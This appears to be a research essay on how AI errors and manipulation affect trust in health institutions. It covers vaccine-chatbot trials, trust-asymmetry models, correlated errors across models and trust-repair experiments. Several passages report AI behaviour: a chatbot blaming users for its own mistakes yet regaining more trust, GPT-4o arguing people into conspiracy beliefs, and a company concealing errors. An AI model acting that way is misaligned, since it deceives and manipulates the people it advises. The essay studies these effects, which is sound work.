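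The motive is just as uncertain. A service for passports and benefits has little need to discuss elections, and a cautious engineer might have added a filter to keep it out of politics. But official statistics cover grocery prices, and it is suspicious that the chatbot stopped answering on the day it embarrassed the president. However, it kept contradicting Trump about inflation and later resumed answering the other questions, so if this was deliberate censorship, it was unusually incomplete.

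Whatever the explanation, someone who asked the chatbot only in the afternoon could not tell that it had answered the same question in the morning, and a link to a source is no help when the chatbot gives no answer. Journalists noticed the change because they repeatedly asked the same questions about a famous dispute. They would be much less likely to notice a quiet change in an answer about a drug's side effects.

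The changes may also have affected people's trust in different ways. On the first day, the Democratic senator Adam Schiff shared the chatbot's answer on the election, calling it "a straight answer from someone in the Trump administration". A government chatbot that contradicts the president gives his opponents some reason to think it is independent, and they lose that reason when it stops contradicting him. This is only a guess, because no published poll appears to have measured trust in America.gov or its sources before and after the changes.

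### Fake doctors

Outsiders can also exploit people's trust in experts without access to any institution's systems. In 2024 the *BMJ* reported that scammers were using AI-generated videos of well-known British television doctors, including Hilary Jones and Michael Mosley, to sell supposed remedies on social media. Viewers saw what looked and sounded like a doctor they had trusted for years recommending a product the doctor had nothing to do with.

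In 2025 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact reported on TikTok videos in which David Taylor-Robinson, a University of Liverpool professor who studies children's health, appeared to talk about menopause symptoms and recommend supplements. Someone had altered footage of a talk he had given years earlier. TikTok did not remove the videos until some weeks after he complained. He could not correct what viewers had already heard or find out who they were.

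Like the CIA's sham vaccination campaign in Pakistan, this kind of deception may cause people to lose trust in someone who did nothing wrong. The deceivers usually want money, but the same methods would work for a false warning about a vaccine. Using an authority's name may also help a false claim spread. KFF's *AI in Health Care Moves Toward More Autonomous Roles* (2026) notes recent research in which people were more willing to share false claims attributed to authoritative sources.

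A fake video can do harm even when people don't believe it. Vaccari and Chadwick (2020) showed about 2,000 people in Britain a fake clip of Barack Obama. More people were left unsure whether the clip was real than were fooled by it, and those who were unsure trusted news on social media less. Fake doctors might do the same to health advice online. If so, the main effect would be to make patients warier of every doctor they see on a screen, including the real ones, rather than to make them believe in useless supplements. Some wariness is sensible now that anyone can fake a doctor, but it would do harm in an epidemic, when agencies need to reach people quickly. No study seems to have measured patients' trust in a real doctor or hospital before and after an impersonation.

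### Conversations that change minds about vaccines

The best evidence that AI affects vaccination comes from trials that randomly assigned people to use a chatbot or not. Altay, Hacquin and colleagues tested a chatbot in France that gave prepared answers to questions about COVID-19 vaccines. Lee and colleagues gave chatbots to people in Thailand, Hong Kong and Singapore who were unvaccinated or late with a dose, or who looked after a child who was. Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025) tested language models on parents hesitant about the HPV vaccine. Hou and colleagues (2025) gave parents of Chinese schoolgirls a chatbot for two weeks.

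| Trial | Participants | Main result | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altay and colleagues, France | 701 | standardised effects of 0.12 on intention to vaccinate and 0.23 on attitudes | the main effects are from straight after the chat |
| Lee and colleagues, three Asian countries or territories | 2,045 | better in one group, worse in two | measured after a week's use |
| Sehgal and colleagues, US, Canada and UK | 930 | intention 7.1 to 10.3 points higher out of 100 than with no message | faded by 15 days |
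| Hou and colleagues, China | 2,671 | 7.1% of daughters vaccinated or booked in, against 1.8% without the chatbot | measured over the two weeks |

Sehgal and colleagues ran the most informative comparison, because they also gave some parents ordinary public health material to read. The chatbots did no better than this material, and the one that gave short, conversational replies did worse. The reading material still had an effect after 45 days, but the chatbots no longer did. A three-minute chat may therefore add very little if an agency already has a good leaflet. But an effect that disappears in two weeks can still matter if the parent books an appointment on the first day.

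The Chinese trial suggests that some parents do act. Hou's team counted vaccinations and appointments, while most vaccine trials ask only what people intend. The increase of about five percentage points is large compared with the 1.8% in the other group, but more than nine in ten parents with the chatbot still arranged neither within two weeks. Parents with the chatbot were also more likely to consult a health professional, so it may have worked partly by sending them to a person they trusted.

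The results in the three Asian countries and territories show that a chatbot can put people off a vaccine even when nobody intends it to. Among people responsible for children in Singapore, 29% of those with the chatbot lost confidence in the vaccine's safety, compared with 10% of those without. In Hong Kong, 26% became less willing to have a child vaccinated, compared with 12%. In Thailand the chatbot seemed to protect confidence, since only 4% of users lost confidence in the vaccine's effectiveness, compared with 17% of non-users. The researchers made many comparisons in small groups, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Reading about side effects may also have worried some people who had not thought about them before.

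In KFF's May 2026 poll, people who often asked chatbots about health were more likely to believe vaccine myths, even after adjusting for age, education, race and party (AInauten, *Frequent AI chatbot users more likely to believe anti-vaccine myths, poll finds*). The French and Chinese results seem to show the opposite, possibly because they come from trials, where researchers decide who uses the chatbot and usually instruct it to give accurate information about the vaccine. Outside trials, people who already doubt vaccines may turn to chatbots because they distrust their doctors, and they choose their own questions.

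Researchers have good ethical reasons not to build a chatbot that talks parents out of vaccinating, so the evidence on deliberate manipulation comes mostly from other subjects. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) reported that a conversation with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20% on average, and the effect had not faded two months later. In later experiments, Costello and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o argue for or against a conspiracy theory that the participant was unsure about, and found that the model raised belief about as effectively as it lowered it.

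These participants were undecided and the subject was not vaccines, so the result may not apply to a parent deciding about a child. A conversation that corrected the false claims undid the damage, and GPT-4o was much less persuasive when arguing for conspiracy theories if the researchers told it to use only accurate information. But people who had just heard the AI argue for a conspiracy theory trusted AI more than those who had heard it argue against one.

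## What does a simple model of trust say about AI errors?

Few surveys have measured trust both before and after real AI failures, so estimates of the damage are mostly guesswork. A simple mathematical model can make the guesses explicit. Psychologists and economists have several explanations of why trust is easier to lose than to regain, and combining them in one formula makes it easier to see which matter most for AI errors.

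### Does bad news count for more than good news?

In 1993 the psychologist Paul Slovic proposed the asymmetry principle, which holds that trust is much easier to destroy than to create. His data, archived as *Role of Trust in Risk Perception and Risk Management, April 1992* (Slovic, 1998), come from a survey about an imaginary nuclear power plant. Respondents rated how much each of 45 possible news events would raise or lower their trust in the plant's managers. Bad news had a much greater effect than good news.

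The good and bad events in Slovic's survey were not necessarily equally important, which makes it weaker evidence than it may seem. An accident is bigger news than a year without one. Slovic also asked people to rate each event as though it were the only one, so the survey can't show how a long run of good news adds up, which is what an institution recovering from a scandal depends on.

People's existing trust also affects how they respond to news. *New Information and Social Trust* (Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues, 2002) reports two surveys about the nuclear power and food supply industries. People who distrusted an industry reported less trust than others after both good and bad news. Those who distrusted the nuclear industry also saw good news as less positive than others did, and found bad news more informative than good news.

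Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, tried to separate the two explanations by asking 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. Bad news again had more effect than good. But British opinion leaned against such food, so people may have believed the news that fit their existing views. Those with firm views, for or against, mostly interpreted events to fit them. Among people with no firm view, bad news still had the larger effect, so the asymmetry is probably real for them.

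All of these people were reacting to imagined news, but experiments in which people work with an automated system show a similar pattern. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) sums up earlier studies in which failures changed people's trust more than successes did.

### When people stop coming back

Someone who no longer trusts a clinic may stop going there, and then has little chance of finding out that it has improved. Levine (2021), in *The Reputation Trap*, used game theory to work out when this can leave an institution with a bad reputation permanently.

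Levine's model is abstract, but a clinic can illustrate it. In each period, the clinic decides whether to make the effort to give good care, and a patient decides whether to go without knowing the clinic's choice. A visit earns the clinic one unit, and good care costs it a fraction *c* of that unit. The next patient learns how the clinic behaved if this patient goes, and may still learn it, for example from an inspector, if this patient stays away. Patients go only when the latest report is good.

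For the clinic, effort is worthwhile if

δ × p × (1 − c) > (1 − δ) × c

Here δ is the weight the clinic gives to the future, between 0 and 1, and *p* is the chance that the next patient learns of its effort. When patients are coming, *p* is 1. If *p* drops to 0.1 when they stay away, and δ is 0.9, a clinic with a good reputation makes the effort as long as *c* is below 0.9, while one with a bad reputation makes it only if *c* is below 0.47.

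If *c* is 0.6, two otherwise identical clinics will behave differently because of something that happened long ago. The one with a good reputation works to keep it, while the other has no reason to try because hardly anyone would notice, and so it comes to deserve its bad reputation. It escapes only when someone takes over who gives good care regardless of the effect on the clinic's reputation. Better information would also help. If outsiders had a 50% chance of learning about its effort, the clinic would make the effort whenever *c* was below 0.82.

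Levine points out that there is no trap if the institution decides how hard to try after seeing that someone has come. A doctor with a patient in the room can do this. The trap applies to decisions an institution must make in advance, such as how thoroughly to test an AI assistant before putting it on its website.

Levine also assumes that people who use a service find out how good it was, but patients often can't. Other economists have modeled cases where even customers are slow to discover poor effort. These models can produce the opposite pattern, in which institutions with a good reputation rely on it and make less effort, while those with a bad reputation work hard to rebuild it. It is not obvious which pattern is closer to medicine.

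Nobody seems to have tested the trap on a real health institution, and the vaccine record supports it only in part. In the Brazilian state of Acre, HPV vaccination was at its lowest nine years after the first girls fell ill. But the Danish and Irish authorities worked harder after parents lost trust, and much of the vaccination coverage came back. Parents who refused the vaccine could also see that other people's daughters were fine after having it, so they could get good news about the vaccine without using it.

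### Inheriting a bad name

A patient who meets a new doctor knows little about that doctor's record and has to rely partly on the hospital's. *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole, 1993) uses this kind of ignorance to explain why corruption persists in some countries long after the people who started it have gone.

A hospital example with invented numbers shows how the model works. Suppose 40% of the doctors would never take secret payments from drug companies, 10% always would, and 50% would if they stood to gain overall. Each year a tenth of the doctors leave, and new ones with the same mix replace them. If a doctor has ever taken a payment, a patient has an even chance of finding out. In normal times, the 50% who could go either way stay honest because patients trust them more if they do, and a doctor with no known payments has a 94% chance of being honest.

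Then for one year the payments are so large that all of the 50% accept them. These doctors have now damaged their records, so they have less reason to refuse the next payment, and they keep accepting. The year after, a doctor with no known payments has only a 62% chance of being honest, even if every undecided newcomer refuses to take money. If patients need that chance to be at least 80% before they trust a doctor with anything serious, they will remain suspicious until the eighth year.

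The newcomers therefore face seven years of suspicion that they did nothing to earn. If the payments are tempting enough, staying honest until the suspicion ends isn't worthwhile, so they take the money too. The next year's newcomers face the same choice, and the suspicion never ends. In the abstract, Tirole (1996) describes the newcomers as suffering from the "original sin of their elders".

In this theory, a short crackdown can fail completely. One honest year barely shortens the wait for trust to return, and doctors go back to taking payments once the crackdown ends. To recover, the hospital needs a minimum number of honest years in a row. Recovery is more likely if tainted members leave quickly, if outsiders can see individual records more clearly, if a good reputation is worth more, or if cheating pays less. Tirole also considers a firm whose customers never learn which worker made the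 product. If such a firm relies on ordinary departures and dismisses only the cheaters it catches, it may never recover. Its only chance may be to replace the whole workforce, including honest workers, because it can't tell who is honest.

Group reputations do matter in practice. *Firms and Collective Reputation* (Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2023) found that after Volkswagen's 2015 emissions scandal, buyers valued other German carmakers' cars at $2,057 less on average, and those carmakers' annual sales fell by 34.6%. The study doesn't show that newcomers go on to cheat, though, which is what makes a bad reputation permanent in Tirole's theory.

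The theory fits deliberate misconduct better than honest mistakes. When applied to AI, it describes the incentives of the people who build, buy and supervise the systems. If patients assume that all medical chatbots are alike, a company that tests its chatbot carefully gets little credit and has less reason to keep paying for the tests.

### A worked example

The simplest way to put these ideas into numbers is to treat trust as a running score:

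trust = a ÷ (a + b)

In this formula, *a* counts a person's good experiences with an institution, and *b* counts the bad ones, with extra weight. A score of 1 means complete trust.

In *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, Guo and Yang (2020) fitted a formula of this kind to 39 people in a simulated surveillance task. Drones flagged possible threats with a reliability of 70% to 90%, and people rated their trust after each of 100 trials. The formula's predictions were typically off by about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.10 and 0.14 for two older methods. Guo and Yang refitted the formula to each person's own ratings every ten trials, which helped its accuracy.

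For most people, the best fit gave failures more weight than successes. The formula couldn't match the swings in some people's trust, and it also didn't suit four people who almost always reported very low trust whatever the drones did. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) used the same approach and again found three types of people.

Suppose someone starts with *a* = 90 and *b* = 10, so trust is 0.90. If each bad experience counts as much as five good ones, this person has had 90 good experiences and two bad ones. The numbers from here on are invented too.

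Part of the asymmetry comes from the arithmetic. At this level, one more good experience raises trust by 0.001, while one more bad experience lowers it by 0.009, even if bad experiences get no extra weight. A person who already trusts an institution learns little from another good visit. By the same formula, someone with very low trust should react more to good news than to bad. Cvetkovich and colleagues found that distrustful people considered bad news more informative, so the formula probably overstates how easily such people can be won back.

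Now a scandal adds 60 to *b*, and trust falls to 90 ÷ 160, or 0.56. To return to 0.85, *a* must rise to about 397, which takes 307 more good experiences, or 3.1 years at 100 a year. Recovery slows as trust rises. The first 73 good experiences raise it to about 0.70, and reaching 0.85 takes about 233 more. A full return to 0.90 takes 5.4 years.

People who trust an institution less will probably use it less. Suppose they would consult it 100 times a year if they trusted it completely, and proportionally less often otherwise. Just after the scandal they consult it at a rate of 56 times a year, and the time to reach 0.85 becomes

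(307 + 70 × ln(397 ÷ 90)) ÷ 100 ≈ 4.1 years

The scandal accounts for only part of the extra year, because under this rule people consulted the institution just 90 times a year even before the scandal. At a steady 90 a year, recovery would take 3.4 years.

Trust may never recover if people stop consulting the institution when it falls below some level. Suppose that level is 0.50. A scandal that adds 90 to *b* lowers trust to 0.47, so people stop coming and good performance alone can't repair it. A scandal that adds 81 has the same effect, but one that adds 79 leaves trust just above 0.50, and it returns to 0.85 in about four years if people keep coming 100 times a year.

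So far the institution in the model has performed perfectly after the scandal, which no real hospital could do. If it instead returns to roughly its old standard, with one bad experience in 50, recovery takes more than twice as long. At one in 25, trust levels off at 0.83 and never gets back to 0.85.

| What happens after a scandal that adds 60 to *b* | Years until trust is back at 0.85 |
|---|---|
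| 100 good experiences a year and no bad ones | 3.1 |
| The same, but people come less often when they trust less | 4.1 |
| 100 experiences a year, of which 1 in 50 is bad | 7.4 |
| 100 experiences a year, of which 1 in 25 is bad | never |
| 100 good experiences a year, and all past experience loses a fifth of its weight each year | 2.3 |

The last row allows for forgetting, which the basic formula leaves out. *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales* (2024) uses a formula that gives older experiences less weight. Forgetting speeds up recovery when people keep seeking advice. If they have stopped, forgetting alone doesn't change their trust, because their good and bad memories fade together and the ratio stays the same. But any new experience then affects their trust more. Ten years after the scandal that left trust at 0.47,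 two good experiences would raise it above 0.50.

People who stay away from an institution regain trust much faster through word of mouth. If they hear of ten good experiences a year from friends and relatives, their trust climbs back above 0.50 after one year. They then start using the institution again, and their trust reaches 0.85 after 5.7 years in all. Permanent distrust therefore depends on people hearing almost nothing good about an institution after they leave it, which is rare for a hospital and rarer for a vaccine.

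### What changes when AI gives the advice

A hundred experiences a year is far more than most patients have with a clinic. Someone who goes four times a year would need 77 years to collect 307 good experiences, so patients who regain trust in a clinic must be relying mostly on what other people tell them. A person who asks a chatbot about health twice a week has about 100 experiences a year, so trust in an AI system could recover much faster than trust in a clinic.

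That assumes people can tell good advice from bad. Participants in the drone experiment could see how the system was performing, but a patient who stays home with a stomach pain may never find out whether the advice to wait was right. In the formula, an unnoticed error counts as a good experience.

Suppose a chatbot is wrong one time in ten, and each error a user notices weighs as much as five good experiences. If users notice every error, their trust settles at 0.64. If they notice only one error in five, it settles at 0.91, although the chatbot is equally trustworthy in both cases. If journalists later expose all the hidden errors, trust drops from 0.91 to 0.64 at once, even if nobody holds the concealment against the company. Users would only be correcting for the errors they had missed, though the drop would look disastrous in a survey.

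Outside chatbots may also lead people to stop consulting an institution sooner. A patient with no alternative may keep going to a clinic they hardly trust. With a free chatbot available, the same patient can leave after a smaller scandal. The clinic then loses its chance to show that it has improved, unless the chatbot sends people back to it.

#### Manipulation and correction

In the table, an ordinary AI scandal adds 60 to *b*. A scandal adds 90 if someone manipulated the system, and 30 if the institution openly corrects the error within days.

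| Event | Added to *b* | Trust afterwards | Good experiences needed to reach 0.85 | Years at 100 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error, corrected quickly and openly | 30 | 0.69 | 137 | 1.4 |
| Error | 60 | 0.56 | 307 | 3.1 |
| Manipulation | 90 | 0.47 | 477 | 4.8, or never if people leave below 0.50 |

There is a good argument for giving manipulation more weight, because a user who learns that someone secretly changed a chatbot's answers has to wonder about all the earlier answers too. Suppose the user in the example stops counting a third of those 90 good experiences. Adding only 60 to *b* then leaves trust at 0.46, as low as the manipulation in the table leaves it.

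The historical evidence for the extra weight is mixed. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann found that parents in Pakistan turned away from other vaccines after the CIA's deception. But Filipinos also lost confidence in other vaccines after the trouble with Dengvaxia, which was mainly an error.

The apology experiments and São Paulo's prompt investigation of its HPV vaccine scare lend some support to giving less weight to errors that are corrected quickly. But neither involved AI, and no one knows whether halving the weight is close to right. A correction can only have this effect if people hear about it. If a company quietly fixes its chatbot, it prevents further errors, but users who read about the original one will still count it fully against the company.

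### One AI model behind several institutions

Patients who lose trust in one hospital can usually go to another, but that may no longer help if both rely on the same AI model. Researchers call this shared reliance algorithmic monoculture. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan with formalising the idea in 2021. They showed that a shared method can look best to each organisation and still leave society worse off than a variety of less precise methods would, because everyone using the shared method makes the same mistakes.

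Suppose five health institutions each have a 5% chance of a serious failure in any year. If the failures are independent, the chance that all five happen in the same year is 0.05⁵, or about 3 in 10 million. If every failure comes from a fault in one shared AI model, all five institutions fail together in one year out of 20, on average. The expected total is 0.25 failures a year in both cases.

| Where the risk comes from | Expected failures a year | Years with at least one failure | Years in which all five fail |
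|---|---|---|---|
| Each institution separately | 0.25 | 23% | about 3 in 10 million |
| One-tenth from a shared AI model | 0.25 | 21% | about 1 in 200 |
| Entirely from a shared AI model | 0.25 | 5% | 1 in 20 |

The middle row matters most in practice, since few institutions will fail only because of an AI model. Even if only a tenth of the risk is shared, a simultaneous failure that would otherwise practically never happen could well happen within a lifetime or two.

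A shared model also has advantages. Years with any failure become much rarer, and one correction can fix the problem everywhere. The model may be better, too. If it cut each institution's yearly risk of failure from 5% to 1%, the expected number of failures would fall by four-fifths and many patients would be safer, but all five institutions would still fail together once in a hundred years on average.

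Five hospitals failing at the same time is probably worse for trust than the same five failures spread over 20 years. When hospitals fail separately, a patient who leaves one can find another that still deserves trust. The hospitals also disagree when one is wrong, which gives patients and doctors a chance to notice the error. When all five give the same wrong answer, a second opinion seems to confirm it, and the error may last longer. Once people discover it, they have good reason to distrust all five at once.

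#### Would different AI models help?

Even if institutions bought their AI from different companies, the models would make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a second set, of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

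Models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies, which is worrying because institutions will want the most accurate ones. Some of the agreement may be harmless. If the official answer to a question is wrong, good models will agree on the right one and the test will count this as a shared error. Some wrong answers are also tempting enough to fool almost anyone, including doctors.

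Forecasting tests also suggest that AI models share errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) gave 568 yes-or-no questions about events to OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean the errors rose and fell together perfectly. These figures probably overstate the models' shared flaws, because surprising events lead all forecasters, including humans, to make errors.

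Copies of the same model are even less use as a check on each other. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.68 between the errors of copies of one model. The worth of ten such copies, counted in independent forecasters, is

10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.68) ≈ 1.4

Ten copies of the same AI model trading in a simulated market were right 67.6% of the time, no better than one copy alone, at 70.2%. A hospital that asks its AI model the same question ten times, or has one copy check another, may get little more than a single opinion. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about layered safety systems, which work only if the layers fail under different conditions.

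Kim, Garg and their team also simulated how shared errors affect job applicants. Each of 20 firms picked an AI model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the firms had judged independently. Some of those applicants were presumably weak, so not all of these rejections were errors. But a patient whose symptoms AI models tend to misread could similarly go from clinic to clinic and get the same wrong answer.

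No one appears to have measured how often different AI models give patients the same dangerous advice. The models in these tests are also older than the ones hospitals would buy today. Using several suppliers probably reduces the risk of a simultaneous failure, but calculating that risk as though the models were independent would be a mistake.

### Which assumptions the evidence supports

The formula predicts that a long record of good experience protects an institution, which fits the evidence fairly well. If the person in the example had ten times as much experience, both good and bad, the same scandal would lower their trust only from 0.90 to 0.85. With a tenth as much, their trust would fall to 0.13. That could explain why young people's trust changes more than older people's, and why Italians who came of age during the "Clean Hands" scandal still trusted politicians less 25 years later.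 Alsan and Wanamaker applied a related idea to the Tuskegee study, modeling how earlier beliefs and experience with doctors affect whether people seek care.

There is less support for the idea that trust returns through a steady accumulation of good experiences. Spaniards regained much of their lost trust in politicians within about three months of the Bárcenas story. It seems unlikely that politicians had done enough good by then to earn it back, and people had probably just stopped thinking about the scandal. In Japan, HPV vaccination stayed near zero for six years and then rose when the government sent out letters, which looks more like a response to a decision than the slow recovery the formula produces. Parents also have little good experience to accumulate, because the vaccine prevents a cancer that might otherwise develop decades later.

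The model's least realistic assumption, that everyone gives up on the institution at the same cut-off of 0.50, produces its most dramatic result. People give up at different points, as the Danish consultants' distinction between unwilling and hesitant parents suggests. If the model used many different cut-offs, slightly more people would give up after a slightly worse scandal, with no sudden change at 80 or 81.

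The recovery times also can't be used as forecasts, because nobody has measured *a* or *b* for a real institution, and a poll answer is not equivalent to a score of 0.90. Even a perfect measure of trust would not show how many good experiences recovery requires. If every count in the main example were divided by ten, the person would start with nine good experiences, the scandal would add 6 to *b*, and ten good experiences would follow each year. Trust would still fall from 0.90 to 0.56 and still take 3.1 years to reach 0.85, so a survey of trust could not distinguish this case from the original, even though recovery would take 31 good experiences instead of 307.

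## Would the remedies that worked before work when AI is involved?

When officials brought vaccine programmes back, doctors could examine the girls who had fallen ill, health services knew who had missed the vaccine, and the vaccine mostly stayed the same while experts investigated. An institution whose AI has given bad advice may have none of these advantages. The conversations were private, the AI company may already have replaced the model, and perhaps nobody can explain why it gave the answer it did.

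These problems are easier to handle in some arrangements than in others. The judgements in this table are rough because nobody appears to have tried these remedies on a real AI failure and measured trust before and after.

| Remedy | Institution's own AI | Expert using AI | Outside chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast response | good, if the institution can contact the people affected | good, since the expert knows the patients | poor, since only the company can contact users |
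| Trusted messengers | good, if they check the advice independently | good, if they don't rely on the same model | fair, if users also talk to a doctor |
| Apology | good | good | fair from the company, misplaced from an agency that did nothing wrong |
| Independent inquiry | good, if the institution kept records | fair, if the expert noted what the AI advised | poor without the company's help |
| Compensation | good | good | poor, since it is unclear who should pay |
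| Structural reform | good, if it also covers later models | fair | poor, since the institution has no control |
| Candour about uncertainty | fair | good | poor, unless someone outside tests the chatbot |

### When a machine apologises or explains

*Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?* (Chen, Luo and Yin, 2025) reports one of the few trust-repair experiments about medical advice. The researchers showed 512 people, recruited through a Chinese survey platform, a conversation in which an AI doctor gave doubtful advice about fish oil supplements. Average trust fell from 5.3 to 3.2 out of 7. The AI doctor then blamed either the information it had retrieved or the user, for providing too little detail, and trust rose to 3.9, recovering about 32% of the loss.

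Taking the blame worked slightly better on average than blaming the user (4.0 against 3.8). But of the eight versions that Chen and colleagues tested, a human-looking AI doctor that blamed the user and added some kind words won the most trust (4.4). If a hospital followed this result, its friendly chatbot would blame patients for its own mistakes, and it might win back more trust than an honest chatbot even though it deserved less.

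*Building and Repairing Trust in Chatbots* (Mou, Ye and Ma, 2026) also found that friendliness protects trust. In the experiment, 132 students invested virtual coins over seven rounds on the advice of a chatbot, though a research assistant was really typing its replies. The researchers rigged the fourth and sixth rounds to lose money. Students whose chatbot talked to them as a friend kept their investments steadier after the losses than students whose chatbot called them "master". Both groups had the same losses, so the friendly tone wasn't a sign of better advice.

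The evidence that explanations restore trust is weaker than it first looks. Han and Ko (2025), in *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory*, gave 294 people three rounds of investment advice. For some, the second recommendation lost money, and half of that group then read an explanation of what had gone wrong. Trust rose more between the second and third rounds among people who read the explanation, and Han and Ko conclude that it helped. But final trust was almost the same with the explanation (4.75 out of 7) as without it (4.73), so the people who read it must have had lower trust in the second round, before reading it. The two groups had also started at about the same level, so the larger rise may have been a return to normal.

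Martell, Baweja and Dreslin (2025), in *Mitigative Strategies for Recovering from Large Language Model Trust Violations*, showed 68 people a language model's answers to 20 trivia questions, with a mistake in the third answer. Each participant got one of three remedies: confidence scores, an explanation of what the system could do, or some control over it. Trust recovered slowly as correct answers accumulated, at the same pace in all three groups. No group went without a remedy, so we can't tell whether the remedies helped.

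Admitting a mistake seems better than ignoring it. In *Evaluation of Failure Communication Strategies for Trust Repair in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), people building LEGO cars with instructions from an AI assistant trusted it more when it reported its own mistakes than when it ignored them. Early admissions tended to work better.

Trust is much harder to repair after repeated failures. The World Economic Forum's *Here's why we struggle to trust robots after a few mistakes* (2023) describes an experiment with 240 people in which a robot made three mistakes. Apologies, denials, explanations and promises all failed to restore trust fully. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) cites an experiment in which a robot that promised to do better and then failed again lost more trust than one that had not responded at all. An AI company usually can't guarantee that its model will never repeat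 an error, so it would be wiser to promise something it controls, such as telling users whenever it finds an error.

Showing that a system has improved may restore trust better than promising that it will. Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, cite research in which people who saw a real improvement ended up trusting the system more than they had at the start. In their own experiment, a chatbot called Drew chatted with 120 people and told them something false about health, for instance that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Later, Drew, a web page or an "expert" chatbot corrected the claim. All three corrected people's beliefs about equally well, but people rated Drew's trustworthiness at 5.6 out of 7 when Drew had corrected the claim and 4.8 when another source had.

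A company that cared only about its chatbot's reputation would therefore keep outside experts away from its mistakes. For the public, it matters more that people stop believing the error, and the web page achieved that as well as self-correction did. Participants rated Drew only at the end, so self-correction may have prevented a loss of trust or only reduced it. The researchers also wrote the correction in advance, whereas a real chatbot often cannot detect its own mistakes.

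Chen, Han, Sen and Mou's teams each measured trust within a single session. Nobody knows whether the regained trust would have lasted until the next day, let alone for the years that vaccine programmes needed.

### Who should apologise?

In the experiments with the accused accountant, an apology worked best after an honest mistake. Most AI errors are honest mistakes by somebody, but it is hard to find the right person to apologise for them. *Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025) summarises the philosopher Nick Smith's list of what a full apology contains. Among other things, the person apologising is responsible for the wrong, accepts the blame and commits to reform. *Beyond bullshit* argues that chatbots can't do this, because they only echo the kinds of things people say when they are sorry.

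A chatbot may apologise to one patient for a wrong answer and give the same answer to the next patient a minute later. People also seem unsure what to make of such apologies when the error is serious. Ashktorab and colleagues asked 162 people to choose between pairs of chatbot apologies. Participants generally preferred apologies that explained the mistake, but they had no clear preference when the chatbot had invented a reference.

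A hospital that puts an AI assistant on its website can apologise properly for its errors, since the hospital chose the assistant and can withdraw it. A doctor who passed on a model's mistake can apologise for not checking it. When an outside chatbot misstates a health agency's guidance, the chatbot's company should apologise, and the agency should correct the advice but has nothing to apologise for.

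The developer and the institution may blame each other, as the eating disorders charity and the company behind its chatbot did. Sparrow and Hatherley (2019) argue in *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* that responsibility is easier to assign than it seems. The designer is responsible for how the AI is built and performs, the doctor and the hospital usually share responsibility for using it, and the doctor is responsible for acting on its advice. Nobody can predict exactly how a cancer drug will affect a patient either, but we can still ask whether the doctor was right to prescribe it.

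That answer works well for a hospital but much less well for someone at home with a chatbot. No doctor or hospital is involved in the conversation, which leaves only the company and the patient, who can't judge the advice.

#### Liability and compensation

Courts have begun to hold organisations responsible for what their chatbots tell people. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that, in effect, the chatbot was responsible for its own words. A clinic whose chatbot misinformed a patient would probably face a similar ruling, although one small claims case in Canada doesn't bind courts elsewhere.

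A 2024 EU directive treats software, including AI, as a product, so people it injures can claim compensation without proving negligence. The directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Courts will still have to decide whether a bad answer from a general chatbot counts as a product defect.

Compensation also requires evidence that bad advice caused the harm. A patient who stayed at home with an inflamed pancreas may have the AI conversation on their phone, but they would still have to show that they would otherwise have gone to hospital. It is often similarly hard to prove that a vaccine made a particular child ill. The United States runs a fund that compensates people for certain vaccine injuries without asking them to prove fault, and a small tax on each dose pays for it. AI companies could pay into a similar fund for people harmed by AI medical advice, though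 no country appears to have one.

Money alone probably wouldn't restore much trust. Ashktorab and colleagues cite earlier work in which an apology with an explanation improved trust more than compensation did, although compensation left people more satisfied at first.

### Reaching the people who got bad advice

An AI company can correct its advice faster than any vaccine programme can, because a single change applies to everyone who asks from then on. But the change doesn't help a patient who asked yesterday and is still at home, following the old advice to wait for the pain to pass.

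Most such patients won't discover the error by themselves. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people answer reasoning questions, discuss five of them with a language model and then answer again. The model always argued for the right answer with some people and always for the wrong one with others. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the accurate model persuaded them 67% of the time and the inaccurate one 21%. Without this feedback, the accurate model persuaded them 38% of the time and the inaccurate one 48%.

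The questions were deliberately hard. In a trial run with two possible answers to each, people got only 47% right on their own, so they might have caught a more obvious error. But most patients probably find it at least as hard to judge whether a stomach pain is dangerous. And people who do notice an AI's errors don't always trust it less. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49% of participants said such experiences had left their trust unchanged, and 31% reported a significant loss.

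The obvious remedy is for a company to search its stored conversations for a known error and notify everyone who received it, as a carmaker writes to the owners of cars with faulty brakes. Jones and colleagues' results suggest that such notices would bring trust closer to what the chatbot deserves, although their participants got feedback within minutes and on every question. No study seems to have tested notices about wrong health advice, and no law appears to require them in general.

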